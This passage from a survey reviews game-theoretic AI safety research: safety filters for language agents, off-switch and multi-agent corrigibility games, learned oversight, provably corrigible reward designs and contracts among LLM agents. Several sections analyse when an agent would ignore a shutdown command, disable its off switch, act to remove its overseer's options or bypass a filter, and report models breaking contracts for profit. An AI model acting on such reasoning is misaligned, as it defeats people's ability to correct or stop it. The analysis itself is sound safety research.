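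On the last day, an agent with balance b can cancel and keep b − 15, or wait and keep b − 30 at worst. Cancelling is safer, so the value is b − 15. On the day before, cancelling also leaves b − 15, while waiting one day and then cancelling leaves b − 45 at worst, so the value is still b − 15.

On the first day, the agent proposes to spend $70 on advertising. A filter that looked only one step ahead would approve, because the agent's balance would still be $0 after a $30 bill. But the value of the next state would be 0 − 15 = −15, because the agent could then afford neither the $15 cancellation fee nor another bill. The full filter therefore blocks the purchase and cancels the hosting. A more flexible filter could cut the purchase to $55, the largest amount that leaves enough for one $30 bill and the cancellation fee.

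Blocking purchases alone would not always be safe. An agent with $50 on the first day could end up $40 overdrawn by doing nothing, because three bills can add up to $90. Cancelling would leave it with $35.

### What the filter guarantees

Bajcsy and Fisac extend the control theorists' guarantee to AI systems that deal with people. A filter needs a fallback policy, such as cancelling the hosting, and a monitor that predicts whether the fallback would still work after a proposed action. If the fallback works at the start, the system never enters the failure set. The proof is by induction over steps. When the monitor approves an action, the fallback still works in the next state. When it rejects an action, the filter uses the fallback, which is assumed to keep the system safe.

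The theorem holds whatever the agent proposes, so it covers an agent that an attacker has completely taken over, provided every action passes through the filter. It also holds for any fallback, though a poor one makes the filter more restrictive. If the only fallback in the example were to wait, the filter would have to reserve $90 for bills and could allow a first purchase of at most $10.

The guarantee holds, however, only if the monitor is right and the other people act within the range the designer assumed. In the example, a single $40 bill would break it. Allowing for every conceivable bill would block nearly every purchase, so the designer has to decide how much pessimism is reasonable. The theorem also guarantees only that the AI will never reach a state it recognises as a failure. Bajcsy and Fisac note that a chatbot may not detect the psychological harm it has caused.

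### A guardrail that learns to recover

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReGuard, a learned filter for language agents. ReGuard is fine-tuned from Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model. It converts a text description of the situation into an internal representation z, then uses z to estimate Q(z, a), the worst future margin after action a. It does not need access to the internals of the agent it protects, so the same filter can protect different models.

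ReGuard learns by trial and error in a simulator that reports the true margin after each step. The basic training target is

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s′) + γ min{ℓ(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′)},

with γ = 0.99. The added weight on the immediate margin makes repeated updates converge, but it also distorts the value. Suppose the margin stays at 1 until an unavoidable failure, when it drops to −1. The estimate k steps before the fatal action is 1 − 2γᵏ, which becomes positive at k = 69. A failure 70 steps away would therefore look safe even though nothing could prevent it. The tests were too short for this to matter, but an agent that works for hours may take thousands of steps.

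In the driving test, a car moved at constant speed past two fixed obstacles, and the model chose every half-second whether to steer left, right or straight on. Pandya and colleagues compared ReGuard with eight alternatives, each of which steered throughout:

| Driver | Reached the goal safely (%) | Failed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with the car's exact position | 85.2 | 13.2 |
| Model trained to copy that filter's choices | 81.9 | 16.2 |
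| ReGuard | 77.3 | 18.8 |
| Model trained on a judge model's opinion of each action | 44.4 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o | 31.7 | 68.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.4 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.8 | 76.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 22.3 | 72.5 |

The general-purpose models had no training for this task, and newer ones might do much better. The more useful comparison is between ReGuard and the model trained on a judge model's predictions, since both started from Llama 3.2 1B. Training on what happened to the car worked far better than training on those predictions.

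ReGuard's monitor does not meet the theorem's main condition. It flagged as unsafe only 56 per cent of the proposed actions from which its own fallback then failed to recover. But it almost always agreed with the exact-position filter about whether a safe course existed, so it seems to have learned to judge whether recovery is possible better than it learned to recover.

Pandya and colleagues also let three Llama models drive, with ReGuard stepping in only when it predicted danger, and ReGuard produced the highest success rate for all three. A monitor modelled on Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, had a lower failure rate because it stopped the simulation when it detected danger, an option a real car at speed does not have. Adding a recovery policy barely helped, because the monitor recognised only immediate collisions and often raised the alarm too late.

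In the shopping test, the agent could remove up to five items from a cart to bring its total below $50. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight carts and the untrained 1B model succeeded with five, but a difference of two carts is weak evidence.

In a third test, ReGuard gave driving advice to a simulated person, played by Llama 3.1 8B. The success rate rose from 45 to 64 per cent, and from 26 to 42 per cent when the person listened only to advice that sounded urgent. ReGuard's prompt already contained the correct steering choice, so this mainly tested whether ReGuard could persuade the person. Bajcsy and Fisac warn that people could manipulate others by misusing systems that plan around human reactions.

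None of these tests included an opponent who tried to cause a failure. Pandya and colleagues' recursion also averages over the possible next states, whereas the game would use the worst one. In the budget example, suppose each bill is $10 or $30 with equal probability. After a first purchase of $60, the next state's value is 15 or −5. The average is 5, so the averaging filter allows the purchase, but the agent ends up overdrawn half the time. The driving simulator was deterministic, so this difference did not affect the driving results.

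### Choosing among candidate answers

*Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2025) proposes a filter for models that a company can query but not retrain. The filter starts with several candidate answers to a prompt and a safe fallback, usually a refusal. In the basic version, the model itself answers two yes-or-no questions about each candidate, whether it is helpful and whether it is harmful. The candidate's score on each question is the logarithm of the probability of "yes".

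Let Mᵢ be candidate i's helpfulness score minus the refusal's, Δᵢ its risk score minus the refusal's, and πᵢ the probability of choosing it. A linear program finds the probabilities that

maximise Σ πᵢMᵢ subject to Σ πᵢΔᵢ ≤ T,

where T is the risk budget. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh derive it from the zero-sum game

max over π, min over μ of Σ πᵢMᵢ − μ(Σ πᵢΔᵢ − T),

with μ between 0 and a limit β. The second player sets the penalty μ for exceeding the budget. It chooses 0 if the risk is within T and β if it is not, so a large enough β turns the game into the linear program. This opponent only enforces the budget. Unlike the attacker in Self-RedTeam, it cannot search for a prompt on which the scores are wrong.

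The budget limits the average risk of the mixture, so a single answer can exceed it. Suppose the budget T is 1, a careful answer has M = 2 and Δ = 0.5, and a detailed one has M = 5 and Δ = 3. The program chooses the careful answer 80 per cent of the time and the detailed one 20 per cent. The average risk is then exactly 1, even though the detailed answer's risk score is three times the budget.

Averaging logarithms can also let a very safe answer hide a very dangerous one. If one answer has a 90 per cent probability of being harmful and another has a 0.01 per cent probability, an equal mixture of the two is harmful 45 per cent of the time. But its average log score is the same as that of a single answer with a probability of just under 1 per cent.

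Nguyen and Tran-Thanh prove that if every risk score is within ε of the true score, any mixture that meets a budget of T − 2ε on the measured scores also meets a budget of T on the true scores. The factor of 2 allows for errors in the scores of both the candidate and the refusal. But if the model estimates a 0.1 per cent risk for an answer whose true risk is 90 per cent, the error on the log scale is 6.8, so the budget would have to fall by 13.6.

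### Results of the Safety Game

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh compared the method with six other ways of ranking the same candidates, using five models and four benchmarks. The method came first or tied for first in 14 of the 20 comparisons. The theorem does not cover three of the benchmarks, because they used a softer penalty that can let a mixture exceed the budget.

The fourth benchmark, SORRY-Bench, has 440 unsafe requests. Each comes with 16 ready-made answers that people have labelled as safe or unsafe. The table gives the probability of choosing an unsafe answer.

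| Model that scored the answers | Best other method (%) | Safety Game (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 27.2 | 5.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 29.5 | 14.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.4 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.0 | 41.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.9 | 22.3 |

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh attribute the Llama 3.2 1B result to poor scores from a very small model. They point out that with GPT-OSS-20B, the safest methods selected curt refusals, while theirs selected more informative ones.

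They also compared the linear program with a simple rule that discards every answer above a fixed risk and picks the most helpful of the rest. Both methods used risk scores from Llama Guard. According to the paper's text, the program chose safe answers to 419 requests and the best threshold to 338. However, the paper's detailed table lists 392 for that threshold and gives it a lower probability of an unsafe answer than the program, 10.9 per cent compared with 15.5. At 15.5 per cent, answers drawn from the program's mixtures would be safe for about 372 requests on average, so the figure of 419 may count only the most likely answer in each mixture. These numbers do not support the claim that the program beats every threshold.

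The results depended heavily on the budget. At T = 0, a mixture's average risk score can be no higher than the refusal's, yet the probability of an unsafe answer was 39.7 per cent. The main comparison used T = −2, a budget that even the refusal exceeds. At this budget the program has no solution for some prompts, so the system refuses by default.

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) filters individual tokens instead of whole answers. The filter allows a token only if the expected safety of the finished reply stays at or above a threshold c. The paper proves that this never makes replies less safe on average.

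### When parts of the filter are learned

*Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) proves the guarantee for rules about the order and timing of events when the value function is known exactly. Such a rule could forbid an agent from paying an invoice before someone approves it. But a language agent's designer rarely knows the exact state, failure set or value function, and learning each of them weakens the guarantee in a different way.

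A learned state can omit information about a danger. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) distinguishes failures that a system cannot detect even while they are happening from failures that it can detect but not foresee. A robot with an ordinary camera cannot see that a pan is overheating. It can see a spill, but may not predict one if it cannot tell whether the bottle is full. When an agent reads web pages, an attacker may also have written the text from which the filter infers the state.

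A learned failure set may leave out some harms or include harmless situations. Even a correct one can become outdated, and ReGuard would need retraining if its user set a different kind of limit. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a robot's operator change the failure set at run time by specifying a new constraint, and treats states similar enough to it as failures. The filter then depends on the learned similarity measure matching what the operator meant.

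If the value function is too optimistic, the filter intervenes too late. *When World Models Lie* traces such optimism to errors in the learned model that predicts the next state. It proposes considering a set of plausible next states and using the lowest value among them, which in effect treats the model's error as an opponent in the game. The filter also needs a working fallback. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, lists up-to-date state estimates and feasible corrective actions among the requirements. An agent that has already sent an irreversible payment may have no corrective action left.

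An appendix to the 2025 version of *From Refusal to Recovery* says ReGuard has no formal guarantee, but suggests that statistical tests after training could provide one. Bajcsy and Fisac expect learned filters to offer only statistical assurance for the foreseeable future, which does not rule out very rare disasters.

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) offers that kind of assurance for language agents. It uses logs of past tool calls to estimate a range for the probability of each outcome, then bounds the risk of irreversible harm across the whole range. The bound holds, at a chosen confidence level, for every agent that obeys the filter during a task of limited length. But the logs may no longer reflect how a tool behaves if an attacker later changes what it returns.

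## When does game theory predict that agents will defer to people?

The filters just described protect people only if every action passes through them. An agent could bypass a filter by editing its settings or reaching the same tool by another route. It has less reason to do so if letting people stop it serves its own objective, and a small game shows when that is the case.

### The off-switch game

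*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016) considers a robot that wants whatever is best for a human but does not know exactly what that is. The robot has thought of an action worth U to the human, where U may be positive or negative. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

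A rational human allows the action if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth U or 0, whichever is larger. Acting is worth U and switching off is worth 0, so waiting is never worse than either. Waiting is strictly better on average if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

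| The robot's choice | Expected worth to the human |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Wait for the human | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

The robot gains from waiting because the human's decision carries information about U. If something unrelated to U, such as lightning, tripped the switch, waiting would not help the robot, because its expected value would be a weighted average of −2 and 0, which is never more than 0.

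Real people make mistakes. Let e be the probability that the human blocks a good action or allows a bad one. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10(1 − e) − 0.4 × 20e = 6 − 14e,

which beats doing nothing only while e is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

The more confident a robot is, the fewer human mistakes it tolerates before it stops deferring. If it is 99 per cent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it waits only if the human errs less than about 2 per cent of the time. Sometimes people would want a robot not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

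Designers can make a robot defer more by making it more uncertain, but in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it less useful, and the loss of usefulness was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### When play repeats or questions cost something

The result depends on the game ending after one decision. Suppose instead that there are ten rounds, and that the robot can propose a new action in each, with the same odds and an expected value of 6 every time. If the human presses the switch in the first round, the robot learns that the first action was bad but nothing about the other nine, which have a total expected value of 54. A robot that maximises the human's expected payoff would ignore the command and carry on.

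Defenders of the approach can answer that the human needs a third reply, "not this, but carry on". A rational human would then switch the robot off only if nothing it might still propose was worth having, so the robot would again have a reason to obey. But the human would have to judge everything the robot might still propose instead of a single action. People are likely to make more mistakes in doing so, and mistakes weaken the robot's reason to defer. Splitting the work into small steps makes each judgement easier, but the robot has to ask many more questions.

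Questions take up people's time. A robot that is 99 per cent sure of an action gains only 0.2 by asking a perfectly rational human, so it will act without permission if the lost time outweighs that gain. This is reasonable if the robot is right to be 99 per cent sure, since nobody wants an assistant that asks before opening every email. If it is overconfident, it skips the questions that would have exposed its mistake.

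The robot also becomes less uncertain as it learns, which gives it less reason to defer. This may be harmless if it has learned correctly, but if it has a wrong idea of how people express their wishes, it may dismiss a genuine objection as human error. One response is to have the robot consider many rival models of human behaviour, so that it always gives an objection some weight. This reduces the danger, but designers can't be sure that any of the models is right.

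Another limitation, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out themselves, is that the human is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could disable the switch and find out for itself whether the action was good before deciding, doing so would be worth 6, compared with 6 − 14e for asking a fallible human. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on an agent's other sources of information as well as on how accurate its confidence is. A language agent that can search the web and read a company's records often has such sources. The same paper cites Milli and colleagues' result that an agent with a good model of an imperfectly rational person can serve that person better by acting on their underlying preferences than by following instructions literally.

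### Two agents and one switch

When there are several agents, each one's reason to defer can depend on what it expects the others to do. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that agents that would each defer when alone may not defer when they are in a group.

In their model, each agent acts, waits or switches itself off, and all the agents choose at the same time. With two agents, the payoff is u₁ if only agent 1's action goes ahead, u₂ if only agent 2's does, f(u₁, u₂) if both do and 0 if neither does. The agents and the human all receive the same payoff, but the agents may disagree about how large u₁ and u₂ are likely to be.

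The human knows the true values and chooses among the options the agents have left open. For example, if agent 1 acts and agent 2 waits, the human can choose only between u₁ and f(u₁, u₂). The human picks an option worth v with probability proportional to e^(v/β), so a larger β means more mistakes, especially when the options are close in value.

An agent is individually corrigible if waiting is a best response when all the other agents switch off. A group is corrigible if everyone waiting is a Nash equilibrium and if, in every equilibrium where no agent randomises, each agent does at least as well by waiting as by acting or switching off.

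For a single agent whose belief about its action's worth follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Agrawal and colleagues derive an exact condition. Waiting is a best response if and only if

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

The agent defers when its uncertainty is large enough relative to the expected benefit or harm and to the human's tendency to err.

In their main example, a firm has two advertising campaigns, each run by one agent, and one marketing manager who can stop either. If both campaigns run, they share the budget, and the payoff is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent believes its own campaign is worth 0.48 on average and the other's −0.48, with σ = 1 and β = 1. The table shows agent 1's expected payoff, then agent 2's, for each combination.

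| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent switches off, each prefers waiting (0.49) to acting (0.48), so both are individually corrigible. But if agent 2 waits, agent 1 does better by acting, and if agent 1 acts, agent 2 does better by acting too. The only equilibrium without randomisation is for both to act. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each expects to do worse in this equilibrium than if both had waited. Here, though, the agents have the same goal, and the problem arises because their beliefs differ.

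If the agent waits, the manager can choose to run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. By acting, the agent removes that option.

In general, when agent 2 acts, agent 1 contributes z = f(u₁, u₂) − u₂, and agent 1 will wait only if z satisfies the single-agent condition. In the example, z = 0.4(u₁ − u₂). If agent 1 treats the two values as independent, z has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. The condition fails because it requires a mean of at most 0.16. It also fails for agent 2, whose corresponding mean is 0.576 and limit is 0.36.

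The agents in this example are only just individually corrigible, since 0.48 is slightly below the limit of 0.5. But the failure doesn't require values so close to the limit. If each agent values its own campaign at m and the other's at −m, with m anywhere between about 0.3 and 0.5, then by the same test it is an equilibrium for both to act.

If the payoffs add up, so that f(u₁, u₂) = u₁ + u₂, agent 1 contributes u₁ whatever agent 2 does. Individual corrigibility is then necessary and sufficient for group corrigibility, with any number of agents. Agrawal and colleagues call this case "knife-edge" because a small interaction can break it. When σ and β equal 1, an agent that expects its action to be worth 0.4 will wait if it is alone. If the two actions together earn a bonus of 0.15, its expected contribution rises to 0.55 and it will not wait. An agent that expected 0.3 would still wait with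 the same bonus, so the size of the interaction matters.

The failure also requires a human who makes mistakes. Waiting only adds to the human's options. If the human always picked the best option, no agent could gain by acting or switching off instead of waiting, whatever the other agents did.

An earlier version by Agrawal and colleagues describes two countries' AI systems that detect the same cyber threat. Each system gets a payoff of 6 if both wait for their governments and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the one that waits gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria, so a system that expects its rival to act will act too. The payoffs are invented, but they show how expecting a rival to act can undermine deference even when both sides would be better off if both waited.

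The model does not include communication, which might help agents coordinate on waiting, or agents that answer to different people, which might make deference less likely. It also has not been used to predict what particular language models do, so it shows one way deference can fail but not how often this happens.

### Agents that are unsure which game they are in

Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, had already studied two agents with a human adviser. Each agent chooses one of two actions or asks the human to choose for it, and the agents are uncertain which of several games they are playing. The human picks the agent's better action with probability p and the worse one otherwise. Dable-Heath and colleagues define corrigibility more strictly than Agrawal and colleagues do, because they require that the only equilibrium be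 for both agents to ask.

In one version, the second agent is an attacker, and only the defender can ask for help. The human sees the attacker's move before answering. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad for the defender, the general condition reduces to asking if the human is more likely to be right than the defender's own best guess. A defender that is 80 per cent sure asks only if the human is more than 80 per cent likely to be right. Any relevant uncertainty is enough reason to ask a human who is always right, while asking a human who picks at random never improves the defender's result.

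This is close to the original off-switch game, because the attacker does not know about the human and cannot exploit the defender's decision to ask. The advertising agents, by contrast, stop waiting because they anticipate each other's choices.

When both agents can ask the human, Dable-Heath and colleagues find a surprising region in which an agent asks less often as the human becomes more rational. This region appears when the agents may be playing a game with opposed interests, whose four outcomes pay them (2, 3), (3, 2), (4, 1) and (1, 4). However, if both agents ask a rational human, the model gives each of them its highest payoff of 4, even though no outcome of the game pays 4 to both. The agents might behave differently if the human had to choose one of the game's actual outcomes.

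### The Oversight Game

An agent could also learn from experience when to ask. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), the agent chooses whether to act or ask at every step of a task, and a human chooses at the same time whether to trust or check.

| | Human trusts | Human checks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | The agent's proposed action goes ahead | The agent's proposed action goes ahead |
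| Agent asks | The agent's proposed action goes ahead | The human may replace the action or shut the agent down |

Unlike a safety filter, the human cannot stop an agent that chooses to act. Overman and Bayati designed the model this way to study what would lead an agent to ask voluntarily.

Their guarantee applies to Markov potential games. These are stochastic games in which a single function Φ, the potential, tracks every player's gain from changing its own policy. For each player i and each starting state,

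Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ),

where Vᵢ is the player's expected payoff, πᵢ and πᵢ′ are two of its policies, and π₋ᵢ stands for the other players' policies. A game in which everyone has the same reward is the simplest example, with Φ equal to the shared payoff.

The human's payoff is therefore Φ plus a remainder that depends only on the agent's policy. The theorem also assumes that this remainder does not fall when the agent switches from asking to acting in some state, an assumption called ask-burden. Under these conditions, if the switch does not reduce the agent's payoff, it does not reduce the human's either. This is because Φ does not fall if the agent's payoff does not, and the remainder does not fall by assumption, so their sum cannot fall.

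The result depends heavily on the ask-burden assumption. When the agent stops asking, the change in the remainder equals the human's gain minus the agent's gain, so the assumption means that the human always gains at least as much as the agent. Overman and Bayati therefore treat the conditions as specifications for a designer to meet, and the easiest way to meet them is to give both players the same reward.

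If each player's reward differs from a shared reward by at most κ, and the discount factor is γ, the human can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ) when the agent gains. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that limit is 40. By comparison, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 100. Small differences in incentives can therefore leave room for a large loss over a long task.

In their experiments, Overman and Bayati use a shared reward that subtracts a penalty for each unsafe action and a smaller one for each question and each check. They prove that if some pair of policies is completely safe, the safe pair with the least oversight is stable, meaning that neither player can improve on it without making it unsafe. The designer must be able to say, for every state, which actions are unsafe.

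Independent policy-gradient learners can cycle without converging in a zero-sum game, but in a Markov potential game they converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. That equilibrium need not be safe. Asking only lowers the agent's payoff if the human never checks, and checking only lowers the human's payoff if the agent never asks. Never asking and never checking is therefore an equilibrium, however large the penalty for harm.

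In one scenario from the experiments, a user asks an assistant to give party guests access to a smart lock, without saying which emails count as invitations. Going ahead unchecked carries an 80 per cent risk of a 40-point penalty, an expected loss of 32 points. Asking deducts 3 points, and so does checking. If the human checks with probability h, the agent gains 32h − 3 points by asking, leaving aside effects on the rest of the task, so it learns to ask only if h is above about 9 per cent. The same calculation applies to the human's decision to check, given the probability that the agent asks. If both probabilities start below 9 per cent, the agent learns not to ask and the human learns not to check.

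The experiments started well above that level. Overman and Bayati used Claude Opus 4.5 to turn 144 tool-use scenarios into small decision problems, and trained two versions of Qwen3-30B, a model with about 30 billion weights, one to play the agent and the other to play the human. Before training, both versions chose oversight about 85 per cent of the time at risky steps. The table gives the averages over ten training runs.

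| Kind of step | Agent asks (%) | "Human" checks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 99.2 | 99.8 |
| Safe | 3.9 | 2.7 |

The average score on 30 scenarios held back from training rose from about −20 to 8.4. The models had learned to avoid needless questions as well as harmful actions, although in one run the agent still asked at 19 per cent of the safe steps.

This is good evidence that two models can learn to coordinate their oversight, but much weaker evidence about oversight by people. In these scenarios, a question followed by a check always prevents the harm, whereas a real supervisor might approve a bad action. The descriptions also made the risky steps fairly easy to recognise. One, for instance, stated that the user had given no end time for the guests' access.

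### Rewarding deference directly

Designers can also reward an agent for waiting, whatever it believes about people's preferences. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent five separate scores, in order of priority:

1. Waiting for a person's approval before acting.
2. Keeping the off switch working.
3. Telling the truth.
4. Avoiding irreversible effects.
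5. Doing the task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with weights chosen so that success at the task can never make up for breaking a safety rule. In a single round, the best policy is to wait, leave the switch alone and tell the truth, even if the human is irrational. This policy avoids the off-switch game's dependence on uncertainty, but the agent has to ask before every action. It also doesn't ensure a good outcome, because a careless human may approve something harmful. Nayebi proves that being corrigible and being beneficial are logically independent, and also assumes a vigilant human to obtain both.

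Real scores would have to be learned, and would contain errors. Let ε_model be the largest error in the weighted sum, and let ε_ctrl be how far the agent's policy falls short of the best possible one. The probability that the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or does something irreversible is at most

(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃),

where the Δs measure how much the agent loses by breaking the rules on waiting, honesty and irreversible effects. The idea is that an agent which loses at least Δ with each violation, and is within ε of the best policy, can break that rule with a probability of at most ε/Δ. If all three margins are 10 and the combined error is 0.1, the bound is 3 per cent.

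The bound is harder to use than it looks, for two reasons. The paper's summary refers to mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error over every possible history, which tests on a sample of conversations cannot establish. A designer also cannot simply raise the weights to widen the margins, because a larger weight magnifies any error in the score it multiplies.

The 2025 version extends the bound to many rounds and to agents that create copies of themselves, provided that the copies inherit the same scores. It requires each margin to be larger than 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where γ is again the discount factor and B is the highest total score possible in one round. Δ₃ is always smaller than the fourth weight, and B is more than four times that weight, since each of the first three weights is larger. The requirement can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, which means that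 the agent cares less than a ninth as much about the next round as about the current one. This makes the theorem almost uninformative about agents that plan ahead. Even when the requirement holds, the bound grows by a factor of more than nine with each extra round.

An attacker might also alter the agent's scores. Nayebi's 2026 version penalizes actions that change them, but the penalty does not constrain an agent that someone has already modified. Nayebi proves that no program can correctly decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. If such a program existed, it could determine whether a given computer program P ever finishes by checking an agent that runs P and breaks a rule if and only if P finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P.

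The result rules out a universal safety test with no time limit, but it does not prevent someone from proving that a particular agent is safe. Nayebi therefore proposes checking a fixed number of steps, and argues that this is feasible and can keep the agent's weights private. The check does not cover anything the agent does after the last step checked, and if it works by sampling runs, it can also miss very rare violations.

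## Can rules and contracts make safe behaviour the agents' best choice?

Nayebi's method changes an agent's scores, so only someone who controls the agent can use it. A company that runs an online marketplace usually can't retrain the agents that trade there, but it can change what their actions cost, what information they have about each other and which of their promises are binding. Economists call this mechanism design, which means choosing the rules of a game so that self-interested players produce the result the designer wants.

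### A fine for defecting

In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose an inspector catches each defection with probability d and fines the defector f. Each defection then carries an expected fine of df.

| The other player | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 3 | 5 − df |
| Defects | 0 | 1 − df |

Cooperating is better against a defector if the expected fine, df, is above 1, and against a cooperator if it is above 2. Above 2, a player should therefore cooperate whatever the other does. For this to hold when the inspector catches a quarter of defections, the fine must exceed 8, which is more than anyone can earn in a round.

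A smaller fine can change the players' best responses without making mutual cooperation an equilibrium. If df is 1.5, the best response to a cooperator is still to defect, but the best response to a defector is now to cooperate. In each equilibrium without randomisation, one player therefore defects and the other cooperates.

If the inspector sometimes fines cooperators by mistake, the fine must be larger to deter defection. When this happens with probability w, the condition becomes (d − w)f > 2. With d = 0.25 and w = 0.05, the fine must exceed 10, so a cooperator loses more than 0.5 per round on average to wrongful fines. The agent must also be able to pay the fine. If it has only 5 to lose, the inspector must catch more than 40 per cent of defections, even if it never fines cooperators.

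### Contracts and mediators

Players can also bind themselves by contract. Suppose both sign one that makes a defector pay the other player 3. Against a cooperator, defecting now earns 5 − 3 = 2, and cooperating earns 3. Against a defector, cooperating earns 0 + 3 = 3, and defecting earns 1 because the two payments cancel. Cooperating is again better in both cases. Unlike a fine, the payment stays between the players, but somebody still has to enforce the contract.

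A mediator is a program to which players can delegate their decision, and it works without payments. Under its public rule, it cooperates for both players if both delegate and defects for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is never worse than defecting. If the other player delegates, delegating earns 3 and defecting earns 1. If the other player does not delegate, the two choices earn the same.

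Suppose every player would prefer some outcome of a game to one of its Nash equilibria. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the players can get the better payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if they have contracts or a mediator, or if they play often enough and can see enough of each other's past conduct. In the proof, if anyone departs from the agreed plan, everyone returns to the old equilibrium. But the theorem does not rule out bad equilibria. In the dilemmas they studied, it is still an equilibrium for everyone to reject the contract and defect.

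They tested these rules on six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four social dilemmas. The models proposed the contracts and mediators and voted on which to use. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results after higher-earning models had displaced lower-earning ones.

| Rule | Six models in equal numbers | After selection |
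|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2 |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 23 | Not tested |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32 | Not tested |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59 | 99 |
| Mediator | 70 | 100 |
| Contract | 80 | 100 |

Without a rule, selection drove out GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated often, but with a rule it favoured models that cooperated. The result with a rule is encouraging for markets in which owners keep switching to whichever agent earns the most. However, selection was limited to six general-purpose models, none of which had been trained to exploit the rules.

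The averages also combine unequal payoffs. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114 on this scale and Claude earned 56. A contract can move payoffs between players as well as increase the total, so a generous negotiator may gain little from the cooperation it makes possible.

### When a contract leaves something out

A contract for a one-round game can cover every action, but most real contracts can't. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical models cross a board of red and blue squares. Each move used up a chip of the square's colour, and each player started with chips of only one colour. A player could promise to use its own chips for its partner's later moves, but nothing forced it to keep the promise. On average, players failed to keep 32 per cent of these promises, either by choice or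 because they had run out of chips.

When a program made the agreed payments automatically, the two players' joint score rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. The effect depended on the form of the contract. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished 61 per cent of the time without a contract, 79 per cent with one written in code, and only 46 per cent with one in ordinary language, which a judge model interpreted at each move.

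The ordinary-language and code contracts covered about the same number of squares, and on average neither covered quite enough for both players to finish. The players therefore needed further trades, but they proposed only 1.4 per game under ordinary-language contracts, compared with 3.0 under code. When they refused a trade, they gave the existing contract as a reason 94 per cent of the time under ordinary-language contracts and 74 per cent under code. So an incomplete contract can do harm if agents treat it as complete. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and most played each board only once under each kind of contract.

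Agents may also break contracts that nobody enforces. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) found that language agents frequently broke them for extra profit, even when the contract was easy to keep. When conditions were very uncertain, the agents often negotiated contracts that were inefficient or impossible to satisfy, and did worse than simple rules of thumb.

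### Reputation

In a reputation system, a player's future partners punish defection. If they all see a defection and respond by defecting, the calculation is the same as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation is stable when δ is at least 0.5. But punishing a cheat also means defecting, so a record that lists only a player's actions makes the punisher look like another cheat. In theory, it helps if the record also shows whom each player was facing.

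In practice, the models earned less with the fuller records than with the simpler ones, though the difference is within the margin of error. A cooperative equilibrium existed, but the models did not reason their way to it, and they responded to reputation in ways that the theory does not predict. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. In the prisoner's dilemma, they also tended to cooperate more when further rounds were less likely, although a shorter future gives them less to lose by defecting.

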